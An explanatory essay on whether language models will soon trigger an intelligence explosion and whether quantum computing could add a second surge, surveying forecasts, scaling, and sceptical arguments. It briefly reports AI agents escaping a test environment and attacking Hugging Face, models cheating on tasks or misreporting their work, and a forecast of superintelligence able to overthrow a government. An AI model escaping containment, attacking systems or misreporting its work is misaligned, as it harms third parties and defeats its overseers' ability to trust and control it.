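# Will large language models set off a singularity within a few years, and would quantum computing bring a second?

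## What the two-part forecast says

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point after which technology changes too fast, or too strangely, for people to foresee what comes next. Most accounts of it start from artificial intelligence (AI), because machines that can design better machines would speed up their own improvement. One forecast has two parts. First, a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, will soon be able to automate AI research and will set off runaway progress within a few years. Second, quantum computers, which calculate with the quantum states of objects such as single atoms or superconducting circuits, will later drive another surge. These two predictions have mostly come from different people, and either could come true without the other.

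An intelligence explosion is a large acceleration of AI progress that comes from AI improving AI. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, set the threshold at several years of advances arriving in months or less. (Their co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.) A takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it, and writers call it "hard" or "fast" if it lasts months or less. There could be a slow takeoff without an explosion if, for example, companies simply kept buying more chips and AI took twenty years to go from human level to far above it.

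### What people mean by "singularity"

The term "singularity" entered this debate through the mathematician John von Neumann. Stanislaw Ulam recalled him speaking in the 1950s of accelerating technology approaching a singularity in human history. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), by the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, tied the term to machines. Vinge described a point where "our models must be discarded", because minds greater than human ones would be driving events and people could no more predict the result than animals can predict human affairs. He listed AI as one route to that point, along with computer networks that "wake up", close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. He said he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030, and about four years of that window remain. His definition is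 hard to apply because it describes the limits of forecasters, which nobody has a way to measure.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil used "singularity" for a stage in a long trend. Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, extended the exponential growth of computing power and arrived at 2045. He expected human-level AI earlier, around 2029. The research group AI Impacts explains the gap in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*. By the mid-2040s, the computing capacity built each year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time of writing, whereas the events of the early 2030s would not yet expand intelligence profoundly enough. The date therefore depends on a threshold that Kurzweil picked, since no point on the exponential curve is special.

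In the stricter mathematical sense, a singularity occurs when a quantity grows to infinity in a finite time. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, illustrates this with a model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. Suppose AI systems do all the work of making computers faster, and they run on those computers. The first doubling of speed takes 2 years. The AI systems then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes 1 year, the one after that 6 months, and so on.

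| Doubling | Time it takes | Total time elapsed | Speed compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 years | 2 years | 2 times |
| 2nd | 1 year | 3 years | 4 times |
| 3rd | 6 months | 3.5 years | 8 times |
| 4th | 3 months | 3.75 years | 16 times |
| 10th | 1.4 days | 4 years less 1.4 days | 1,024 times |
| 20th | 2 minutes | 4 years less 2 minutes | about 1 million times |

The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … equals 4, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. With ordinary exponential growth, where every doubling takes two years, the computers would be only four times faster by then.

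Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to reach infinity this way. But such a curve might fit well for a while, until some limit takes over. One likely limit is the time each round of improvement takes. If no doubling could take less than a month, speed would still grow about 4,000-fold a year, which is an explosion by any normal standard, but it would never become infinite. Ord notes that Kurzweil agreed and thought infinite knowledge would be hard to get from a finite world. An intelligence explosion therefore does not need a singularity in the mathematical sense, so arguments against infinite growth do not rule out an explosion.

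People use the word "singularity" much more loosely outside research papers. "We are now, like, in the singularity," OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in an interview for Ti Morse's podcast episode *Sam Altman - How to Start a Startup*, released on 25 July 2026, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*. Days earlier, AI agents running on OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Elon Musk posted much the same sentence about that news. Brian Jackson of the Info-Tech Research Group disagreed, pointing out to Quiroz-Gutierrez that the agents had been pursuing a task set by people and that OpenAI could still shut them down. In *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, Zahn (2026) explained the word to ABC's audience as the threshold at which AI can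 improve itself. That is nearer to the start of an intelligence explosion than to anything Vinge or Kurzweil described.

Altman has not used the word "singularity" consistently. In *The Gentle Singularity*, published in June 2025, Altman wrote that "the takeoff has started" and that the singularity "happens bit by bit", along "one smooth curve". A smooth exponential is close to Kurzweil's picture and rules out the mathematical one. On a podcast released on 6 December 2026, Altman put the event in the future, placing humanity "on the eve of the singularity" (Sanders, 2026, *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*). Altman explained that nobody has good intuitions about what models much smarter than people could do, or how quickly, which is Vinge's sense of the word. These remarks give some indication of the mood in the industry, but they are weak evidence for or against the forecast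 because none of them includes a quantity that anyone could check.

### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

The reasoning behind the first half of the forecast is older than the vocabulary. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, already wrote of an "explosion" once a good enough machine goes to work designing a better one. The version that people still cite is from 1965, in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. I. J. Good was a British statistician, and the argument takes only a few lines:

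1. Call a machine "ultraintelligent" if it can far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

The first three steps are hard to fault, given the definition. The fourth needs more support than Good gave it. It assumes that each machine can design a better one, and that the successive improvements neither shrink nor slow down. If every advance makes the next one harder to find, and the difficulty rises faster than the designers' ability, progress will fade after a few better machines. Much of the modern dispute is about whether research gains can keep up with the rising difficulty.

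Good got some of the particulars right. He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would probably contain a vast artificial neural network and would have to handle ordinary language with ease so that people could teach it. But he was wrong about the date. Vinge quotes his judgement that such a machine was "more probable than not" within the twentieth century. That error is a reason for caution about dates, but it doesn't weaken the argument itself.

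Today's forecast also starts from a weaker machine than Good's, because an LLM only has to do AI research, not beat every human at everything. In the mechanism that Chan and colleagues describe, AI systems enlarge the research workforce, which builds better systems that enlarge it again. The number and speed of these systems could start the process even if none were cleverer than the best human researcher.

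### How a language model is trained and run

An LLM is a neural network, a long sequence of multiplications and additions containing billions of adjustable numbers called weights. To train one, developers collect an enormous amount of text and split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network takes in a stretch of text and gives a probability for every possible next token. Software compares these probabilities with the token that came next, calculates how each weight contributed to the error, and nudges each weight in the direction that would have reduced it. After trillions of tokens, the network continues text very well and has learned grammar, facts and a good deal of reasoning, since these help with prediction.

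Further training makes this text predictor useful. Developers train it on examples of instructions and good responses, then also on problems whose answers a computer can check, mostly in mathematics and programming. The model generates many attempts at each problem, and the training software adjusts the weights to make successful ones more likely. Chan and colleagues credit this method with much of the recent progress in those two fields, but they consider it an open question how well it works in subjects like biology, where feedback is slow and noisy.

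When a company runs the finished model, the weights normally stay fixed. The model produces one token, and the software adds it to the text and feeds the longer text back in to produce the next. A "reasoning" model writes out long intermediate working before it answers. An agent is a model inside a program that carries out the model's commands, such as running code or searching files, and returns the results to it. The weights are a large file, so a company can run as many copies at once as its chips allow. Adding a copy takes only computing power, not the decades needed to raise and educate a human researcher.

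Researchers call this computing power "compute" and count it in elementary arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per weight per token. Training a hypothetical model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens of text would therefore take about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. One chip doing 10¹⁵ operations a second would need 190 years to do this, while ten thousand such chips, working perfectly, would need a week. Running the model and testing new research ideas also use compute, so all three compete for the same chips.

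Scaling laws are patterns that researchers found by training many models of different sizes. When a model, its data and its compute grow together, its prediction error falls smoothly, and each tenfold increase in compute removes roughly the same fraction of the error that can still be removed. Progress is therefore predictable but increasingly expensive. The laws cover only errors in predicting text, so they don't show at what point a model becomes able to plan a research project.

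If a new training technique reaches the same performance with half the operations, the effect is like doubling the stock of chips, and researchers say that "effective compute" has doubled. AI could therefore drive the feedback loop in two ways. It could help design and build better hardware, but new chips and factories take years. It could also improve algorithms, data and code, which a company can put to use almost at once. A software-driven explosion is one that comes from these software improvements alone, with roughly the same chips throughout. Chan and colleagues concentrate on it because its feedback loop is much shorter.

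### What a quantum computer does

An ordinary computer stores information in bits, each of which is 0 or 1. A quantum computer uses qubits, each described by two numbers called amplitudes, one for 0 and one for 1. When neither amplitude is zero, the qubit is in a superposition of 0 and 1. Nobody can read the amplitudes directly. Measuring the qubit gives 0 or 1, each with a probability equal to the squared size of its amplitude, and destroys the superposition.

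Unlike probabilities, amplitudes can be negative, so they can cancel as well as add. Physicists call this interference. A standard operation called the Hadamard gate gives an example. It turns 0 into a superposition with amplitude 1/√2 for 0 and 1/√2 for 1, and it turns 1 into a superposition with amplitude 1/√2 for 0 and −1/√2 for 1. Applying the gate once to 0 and then measuring gives 0 or 1 with equal chances. If the gate is applied twice before measuring, the amplitude for 0 is ½ + ½ = 1 and the amplitude for 1 is ½ − ½ = 0, so the result is always 0, whereas tossing a coin a second time cannot undo the randomness of the first toss.

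A group of qubits has an amplitude for every possible string of 0s and 1s. Fifty qubits have 2⁵⁰ amplitudes, about a quadrillion, and a single operation can change them all. People therefore often say that a quantum computer tries every answer at once, but a measurement returns only one. If someone wants to find a 50-bit password, the machine can put all quadrillion candidates into superposition and run the password check on them in one pass. The measurement then returns a random candidate, which has a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of being right, the same as a blind guess.

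To do better, a quantum algorithm has to make the amplitudes of wrong answers cancel and those of right answers build up before the measurement. Some problems have a structure that allows very large gains, others allow modest ones, and for many no useful gain is known. Hardware is also an obstacle, because physical qubits, the actual devices, are noisy. Long calculations need logical qubits, which are error-corrected units that engineers build from many physical ones.

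### The two claims in testable form

For a forecast made in late 2026, the end of 2030 is a fair deadline for "within a few years." The first claim is then that by the end of 2030, systems based on LLMs will do nearly all AI research, and that as a result, what would have been several years of AI progress at the 2026 pace will take only months.

The claim can fail in more than one way. The models might write excellent code but be poor at choosing questions or judging results, so people would remain the slow part of the process. Or the models might take over the research and the pace might hardly change, because new ideas had become harder to find or experiments still needed scarce chips. An acceleration that came only from buying more chips would not count either, since the claim is about AI improving AI. Evidence for one requirement is easily mistaken for evidence for another. For example,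 Chan and colleagues cite tentative extrapolations in which AI can automate research projects of several months by mid-2028. If those hold, we would know when AI can do the research, but not whether AI progress would then accelerate.

A test also needs a scale for measuring progress, and Ord shows that switching scales can make the same progress look explosive or steady. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo, the standard rating, but Elo is logarithmic, so their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. The compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance is a better measure for the software loop, because we can track how long it takes to halve and whether that time is shrinking. It doesn't capture everything, though, and Ord warns that even unlimited effective compute might not yield systems that excel in fields where nobody can score the answers automatically.

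The second claim has no agreed date. It can be tested as a prediction that, some time after the first surge begins, quantum computers will make AI progress much faster than it would have been with ordinary chips alone. This would require a machine with enough logical qubits to run long calculations. A quantum algorithm would also have to do some calculation that holds AI back in far fewer steps, saving enough to make up for slower and more expensive hardware. Quantum computers might restart progress that had levelled off or speed up progress that was still under way. A speed-up would be much harder to detect, because researchers would have to separate the quantum contribution from everything else that was already accelerating.

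## The case that language models will soon set off an intelligence explosion

People who expect language models to set off an intelligence explosion by 2030 argue that AI research is well suited to automation because it happens on computers, its results are easy to score, and models already do a good deal of it well. Once a model can do the whole job, a company can run a huge number of copies to build better models, which then form a larger and more skilled workforce for the next round.

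### Why AI might automate AI research early

Chan and colleagues think that AI may take over AI research before most other work, because an agent can change a training program, run it and check whether the model has improved, all inside a data centre. It doesn't have to wait for cells to grow, as a biologist does. They also give two commercial reasons, that automated research would put a company well ahead of its rivals and that AI companies have the best data on how they themselves work.

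In 2023 the best models could complete research tasks that take an expert a few seconds. Today's best models complete tasks that take an expert hours or days. Chan and colleagues also collect cases where AI outperformed experts. AI agents found better solutions than people to a research problem in AI safety, and in some settings models predicted more accurately than experts which research ideas would work. One automated system generated ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review for a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference, though workshops can be less strict than the main conference.

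Models sometimes cheat on a task or misreport what they have done, and OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some debugging problems that the company's experienced researchers can solve in hours or days. Anthropic reported that by August 2026 AI was completing 26% of the company's research work with only high-level supervision, which left most of the work to people.

Chan and colleagues guess when models could do more of the rest by extrapolating from tests by METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI can complete, based on the time it would take a human. That length doubled about every seven months at first, and has doubled about every three months since 2024. If a model could do one day's work in September 2026, seven more doublings would take 21 months and bring it to 128 working days, or about six months of work, by June 2028. Their mid-2028 date for months-long projects comes from this kind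 of calculation, which assumes that a long project differs from a short one only in length. But over six months a researcher also has to abandon approaches that are failing and decide what to try instead, and a test with a fixed goal may not measure those abilities well.

Many researchers expect AI's programming skill to lead to the automation of AI research. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers, and 17 described a similar path in which tools speed people up, then agents handle parts of a project under human direction, and eventually systems run the whole research cycle alone. One scientist at a leading AI company thought that a model that was really good at coding would be "almost already very good at ML R&D" (machine-learning research and development).

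### How many AI researchers one company could run

Chan and colleagues estimate the size of an automated workforce with a single division. OpenAI alone has enough computing power for running models to generate about 10¹³ tokens a day. To find how many tokens correspond to a day of research, they take a benchmark in which models work on AI research problems for up to eight hours, the length of a human working day. The models produced 5 × 10⁵ tokens on average. So:

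10¹³ tokens per day ÷ (5 × 10⁵ tokens per researcher-day) = 2 × 10⁷ researchers

The estimate is equivalent to 20 million researchers. The number of tokens that match a day of a researcher's work could be ten times higher or lower, so the estimate ranges from 2 million to 200 million. The leading companies employ only thousands of researchers, so even the low end is hundreds of times the present workforce.

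The estimate assumes that an expert-level model will need about as much compute to run as today's models do. That could easily be wrong, because larger models use more compute per token and reasoning models often do better when they write more. But the conclusion would hold even if the assumption were far off. If each expert-level AI researcher needed 100 times as much compute, OpenAI could still run 200,000 of them. The compute needed for each would have to rise about 10,000-fold before the number fell to 2,000, which is closer to the staff a company has now.

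The sum also counts all of OpenAI's capacity for running models as research capacity, leaving none for paying customers. A company might divert at least some of that capacity to research. One scientist whom Field and colleagues interviewed thought that $100,000 of compute might replace $1 million of researchers' salaries, so a company would earn more by keeping its best model for its own research. A startup founder in the same study disagreed, saying that the companies have to raise billions of dollars every year and need to show investors growing revenue.

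A bigger difficulty is that 20 million researchers would not do 20 million researchers' worth of useful work. Many would duplicate each other's efforts or wait for someone else's result, and Chan and colleagues concede that any number of mediocre researchers might fail to replace one genius. They argue that the effect could still be large, because AI progress would probably slow dramatically if today's researchers were ten times fewer or slower. That is a good reason to think research labour matters at its present scale, but ten times more labour may not help as much as ten times less would hurt, because the first people a company hires usually work on its most promising ideas.

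### Why the loop would run through software

Even at a fixed size, the workforce would make progress faster than it is today, but an explosion requires progress to keep accelerating. The argument is that it would, because the AI researchers would improve the software they run on. If they halve the compute needed for each token, the company can run 40 million copies instead of 20 million on the same chips. If they find a better training method, the next model will be more capable and each copy will get more done.

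Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that AI could become dramatically more capable on the chips that already exist, through better network designs, training methods, data and "scaffolding", the programs that surround a model and let it use tools. They were responding to sceptics who had concentrated on hardware and asked whether AI could design and build better chips quickly enough. Some software gains would take time, since training a new model from scratch can take three months or more, but developers can also keep improving a model they already have.

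Chan and colleagues report that the price of running a model at a given level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. At those rates, a fixed budget would buy 100 times as many AI researchers after between eight months and two years. Part of the fall came from cheaper hardware, so improvements in software alone would take longer to have this effect. For comparison, the number of human researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow 100-fold.

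Engineers have used computers to design better computers for decades without an explosion, probably because people still did much of the work. If AI does half the steps in a project instantly, the project takes half as long, and making the AI better at those steps can't shorten it further. If AI does 99% of the steps instantly, the project takes a hundredth of the time. Each software advance therefore matters more as AI takes over more of the process, which is why the argument depends so heavily on full automation.

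None of this guarantees acceleration, because the difficulty of finding new ideas may grow faster than the workforce. Eth and Davidson, and later Chan and colleagues, think the historical data suggest that the workforce would grow faster, though the data are thin. On that basis, Eth and Davidson conclude that the first systems able to automate AI development fully could create far more advanced ones within months, without any increase in compute.

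### What the mathematics of 2026 suggests about AI research

The newest argument for an early date is that AI's effect on mathematics is a preview of what it will do to AI research (Patel, 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*). Dwarkesh Patel interviews AI researchers at length on his podcast, and earlier in 2026 he thought superintelligence was most of a decade away.

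Patel was struck by how quickly models improved at mathematics. In 2023 they could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2024 they could barely solve any problems from a high-school competition, and in 2025 they won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Early in 2026 they were solving open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, though perhaps only ones that nobody had seriously tried. By the autumn an OpenAI system had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, in 88 hours. Patel attributes these results to the models' great persistence and their ability to connect ideas from neighbouring fields, in a subject where software can check the answer. He thinks much of AI research rewards the same abilities.

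In August 2026, before the Navier–Stokes result, Toby Ord gave a reason not to read too much into proofs. *Mathematics is Much More than Proof* responds to people who thought that human mathematicians would soon have nothing left to do. In Ord's account, machines took over numerical calculation during the twentieth century and much of the manipulation of formulas in the past 40 years. Proof may be next, but Ord considers choosing which questions to ask and inventing new fields to be deeper work.

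Choosing questions is hard because there are so many bad ones. Ord points out that the mathematical statements that fit on one line of a journal outnumber the particles in the observable universe. A machine that went through them one by one, proving each true statement in a microsecond, would not reach the interesting ones before the stars burned out. Good mathematicians somehow find them without looking at the rest. There are no good benchmarks for this skill and no obvious way to score it automatically for training, so Ord finds very little evidence that models have it. People open new fields even more rarely than they find good questions. Ancient mathematicians had everything they needed to develop probability theory, but nobody did so until the seventeenth century. Ord allows that AI may acquire these abilities too, perhaps very soon.

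Patel accepts the description but draws the opposite lesson. AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to ask powerful questions or found new fields, so a great deal is possible without those abilities. He also thinks they matter less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand, and a long list of settled conjectures is useful to them mainly for the theory it inspires, whereas AI companies want training methods that work, whether or not anyone can explain why. Trying thousands of unglamorous ideas would therefore be a very good way to improve a model, even though it would be a poor way to do mathematics.

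His example is the transformer, the network design behind today's LLMs, which Google researchers published in 2017. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, has argued to Patel that someone could have invented it two years earlier. Researchers already knew about attention, the mechanism that lets a network relate distant parts of a text. On this account, the transformer was a combination of available parts, the kind of advance that models have been finding in mathematics.

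The comparison is harder to accept because new training methods are harder to test than proofs. A computer can check a finished proof with little computation, but a new training method needs an experiment on scarce chips, and a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one. Ord's point about choosing questions applies to AI research with some force, because nobody has enough chips to run every experiment. The best evidence for Patel's side is the finding that models can sometimes predict better than experts which research ideas will work.

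Cindy Wu, a critic on the social network X, raised the related problem that before a model can improve at a vague aim such as "general intelligence", somebody has to turn that aim into a score the model cannot cheat. Wu considers this most of the work. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, replied that AI research already has such measures, including how well a model predicts text it has not seen, how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game, and whether a model that had read only texts written before 1700 could work out general relativity. He added that improvements made for one task tend to help with others. For example, researchers designed the transformer for translation, but it also worked for images.

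Wu also argued that progress depends on good data, which someone has to create. Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared training data and network designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data accounted for more of the progress. But most of the improvement in data came from better filtering and better artificial text, and machine-learning researchers can do both without expertise in other fields. This answers part of the objection but is less reassuring about cheating, since models already game some of the tests people set them.

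Another reader told Patel that AI at work looked nothing like what his essay described. Patel agreed that models are still worse than people at almost everything, and said that GPT-6 could solve a Millennium Prize problem but could not edit his videos. His forecast requires only that they excel at AI research. They would then make as much progress in a single year as separates GPT-3 from GPT-6, and general ability would result from that progress.

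### Who forecasts what, and when

Forecasters give dates for different events. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, counts a leading company as having an "automated coder" when the company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The company has a "superhuman AI researcher" when it would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. A later milestone is AI that beats top experts at virtually every task.

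The group is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later raised this estimate to about 75%. At 65%, the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

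Their forecasts have since moved earlier. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made only a slight further change. On 10 November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given even odds of one arriving before 2029.

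The main cause was METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI. From this, the group inferred a speed-up from AI so large that its earlier model had given it less than a 4% chance. Several simple extrapolations now give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028, and the full model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate, gives a median of February 2027. These methods are less independent than they look, because several rely on figures from one company. The group published quickly and warned of possible errors, but doubted that any would overturn the main conclusion.

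Others moved in the same direction that month, but not as far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, gave a 1 in 3 chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down, in an interview that Patel (2026) published as *Paul Christiano*.

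In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo and the more sceptical researcher Ege Erdil estimated the chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put it above 50% and Erdil at around 20%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

| Forecast | Made in | Event | Date or probability |
|---|---|---|---|
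| Eth and Davidson | March 2025 | Far more advanced AI on fixed compute | Possibly within months of full automation; no calendar date |
| *AI 2027* | April 2025 | Takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence | During 2027 |
| Chan and colleagues | September 2026 | AI completes research projects lasting months | Mid-2028, by tentative extrapolation |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably in 2027 |
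| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI able to automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Patel | November 2026 | AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field | By 2030, possibly in 2027 |
| Erdil, reported by Patel | November 2026 | Explosion that yields AI better than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| Kokotajlo, reported by Patel | November 2026 | The same event | Over 50% before 2029 |

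Most of these dates are for what AI will be able to do. Only Erdil and Kokotajlo gave a probability for an explosion by a particular year. Chan and colleagues did not date one, so the prominent names on their paper, including Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, support only the possibility of an explosion. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, reported that they consider it far from certain.

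Surveys offer limited evidence about dates. Field and colleagues found that 20 of the 25 researchers they interviewed counted the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at the leading companies were. But the study gives no probabilities, and the interviews took place in August and September 2025, before the results that changed Patel's mind. The sample also leans towards people who take the idea seriously. The team invited 182 researchers, finding some by searching for papers on terms such as "intelligence explosion" and others through personal contacts.

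More than half of the AI researchers in a newer survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI, as Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*. Someone could favour this policy while thinking an explosion unlikely, because the consequences would be so serious. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies wrote that those companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. These employees have seen more of the work than outsiders have, though many also have a financial interest in its success. They added that it is hard to predict how much automation would accelerate progress.

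## The case that AI progress will speed up without exploding

Most sceptics in late 2026 accept that AI helps to build better AI, but doubt that each improvement helps enough with the next one to cause an explosion. The usual term, "recursive self-improvement", blurs this distinction. METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026) notes that some people use it for any feedback from a model's abilities to the next model, while others reserve it for feedback above a certain strength. Recursive self-improvement in the looser sense has already begun.

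People can also accept one part of the forecast and reject another. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates three claims that many people in AI safety hold together. The first is that AI will soon automate most of the work of building AI and dramatically speed it up. The second is that this will quickly produce systems far more capable than the best people at almost every mental task. The third is that those systems will then transform the world within a few years. Someone could expect an explosion inside AI companies and still think that hospitals and factories will take decades to change.

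### Ramez Naam's argument that the feedback is too weak

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science-fiction novelist who foresaw cheap solar power and batteries, was already arguing against a near singularity in 2014. Hertling's reply, *The Singularity Is Still Closer Than It Appears* (2014), compared the question to the Drake equation, which estimates the number of alien civilisations by multiplying several poorly known factors. Naam now has measurements for some of the factors that bear on a singularity. *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026) concludes that even if AI did all AI research, the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself.

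A loop has strength 1 if each improvement leads, through better research, to another of the same size. Naam estimates the present loop's strength at between 0.1 and 0.2. In the simplest model, a 10% improvement at strength 0.2 would lead to a further 2%, then 0.4%, then 0.08%, and the total would level off at 12.5%. AI would speed up progress somewhat, but the extra gains would fade unless people kept adding chips, money and ideas. At strength 1 the 10% gains would keep coming, and above 1 they would grow.

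In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) accepts that AI is already superhuman at some narrow tasks but argues that real research is much harder for it than benchmarks suggest. He compares forecasts with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their own work. The measure is again the length of task that a model can complete, here with 80% success. Forecasters often estimate this length for new models from an index that combines many benchmark scores. For the best models of 1 September 2026, this method gives 26.7 hours. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's of about 9 minutes. The gaps are smaller when he compares estimates and internal figures for the same models, but they are still 33-fold and 41-fold.

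If the internal figures are right, the extrapolation that AI will complete months-long projects by mid-2028 has the wrong starting point. But Naam cautions that the index may not be a good way to estimate task length, that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies, and that some of the tasks may be impossible. Impossible tasks could matter a great deal at an 80% threshold, because if more than a fifth of the short tasks in a company's records were impossible, even a perfect model would fail to reach 80% on them.

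Naam also argues that large increases in AI activity have produced small increases in research. He reports in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026) that OpenAI used 124 times as many tokens per researcher as before but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments per researcher. An increase of 124 times is about seven doublings, so each doubling of tokens came with about 7% more experiments. This probably understates how much the models helped, because the number of experiments could not have risen much faster than the supply of chips needed to run them, and some of the extra tokens may have gone into designing better experiments.

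Naam also saw no sign in September that AI progress was accelerating. METR weakened that part of the case in November, when it estimated that Anthropic's pace had doubled. Smith (2026) reports in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* that Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who also doubt that an explosion is near, accept that progress has accelerated. Their objection is that each unit of progress has required more research spending than the one before.

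Outsiders cannot fully check METR's estimate because Anthropic removed the most useful evidence from the published report, saying it might help competitors. Salvaggio (2026) notes in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that Anthropic had commissioned the report and was about to go public at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion. Naam calls the redactions irresponsible. They make it hard to know how much weight to give the estimate against the figures from OpenAI and Google, though they do not show that it is wrong.

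AI might do a growing share of AI research without speeding up progress much. Anthropic has reported that more powerful AI was key to maintaining the pace of progress. Naam takes this as a sign that better AI may be needed just to keep up that pace as ideas become harder to find and each advance takes more resources.

Naam argues that extra agents mostly add speed, so they may not overcome these problems even if OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, as Chan and colleagues estimated. In the experiments he collects, groups of agents finish many problems sooner, but the gains on harder problems shrink very quickly and may stop altogether. His extrapolation to a billion agents goes far beyond this small amount of data. OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem is a striking example on the other side, since many people credit it to a large swarm of agents, but the result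 alone doesn't show whether a much smaller group could have found the same proof with more time.

Naam therefore doubts that an explosion will happen at all, but he does not rule it out. He admits forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and says his estimate should change with the data. He also expects AI to improve very fast by the standards of almost any other technology. Noah Smith, who published the essay on his economics blog, is agnostic about the argument and expects the AI of 2040 to look "godlike" with or without an explosion.

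### Whether human text sets a ceiling

Another argument is specific to language models, which learn to continue documents as their writers would have. Even a network large enough to simulate a mind ten times as capable as any person would have no text by such a mind to train on, so it would become extraordinarily good at imitating people. It might write in one pass what a team would need weeks to draft, and it might extrapolate a little beyond the best human work. To get much further, the best models would have to write a new body of text at their own higher level, perhaps as large as the internet, for developers to train the next model on.

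The compute needed to do this would rise quickly. Suppose that a model *k* times as capable needs *k* times as many weights. Scaling laws suggest that its training text should also grow by a factor of *k*. If the model writing that text is *k* times larger too, it uses *k* times as much compute for each token, so producing all the text takes *k*² times as much compute.

If each generation is twice as capable as the last, it needs four times as much computation. If the company's computing power only doubles between generations, each one takes twice as long as the one before: 1 year, then 2, 4 and 8. This is the reverse of Solomonoff's series, so it would rule out a mathematical singularity. But if chips and algorithms together became more than four times as productive between generations, each generation would take less time than the last. Also, nobody knows how many weights a model needs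 to be "twice as capable".

Human text may also teach a model more than human ability, because it contains information about the world that its writers could not have predicted. A scientist who writes up a physics experiment already knows the result. A model needs some grasp of the physics to predict that result well, so predicting it may be harder than writing the paper.

Reinforcement learning, the usual name for training on problems with checkable answers, is a more direct way past the ceiling because it rewards a correct answer whether or not any person could have produced it. For example, no human mathematician had written a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem for a model to imitate. The claim that LLMs cannot exceed the people they learned from is therefore out of date, at least where a computer can check the answer.

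The supply of data is still a problem. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that internet data will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress past 2028. People may also struggle to provide useful demonstrations for models that outperform them. More of the progress would then have to come from data that models generate and from feedback on their attempts.

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) replies that the amount of data need not keep growing, because software progress largely means getting the same ability from less compute and less data. Researchers can also use the same data in many experiments. Data quality is a more serious difficulty. Companies now improve their data by drawing on human skill. OpenAI, for example, has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build sample financial models. Once AI models surpass the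 best human work, they will have to create better examples than any they have seen.

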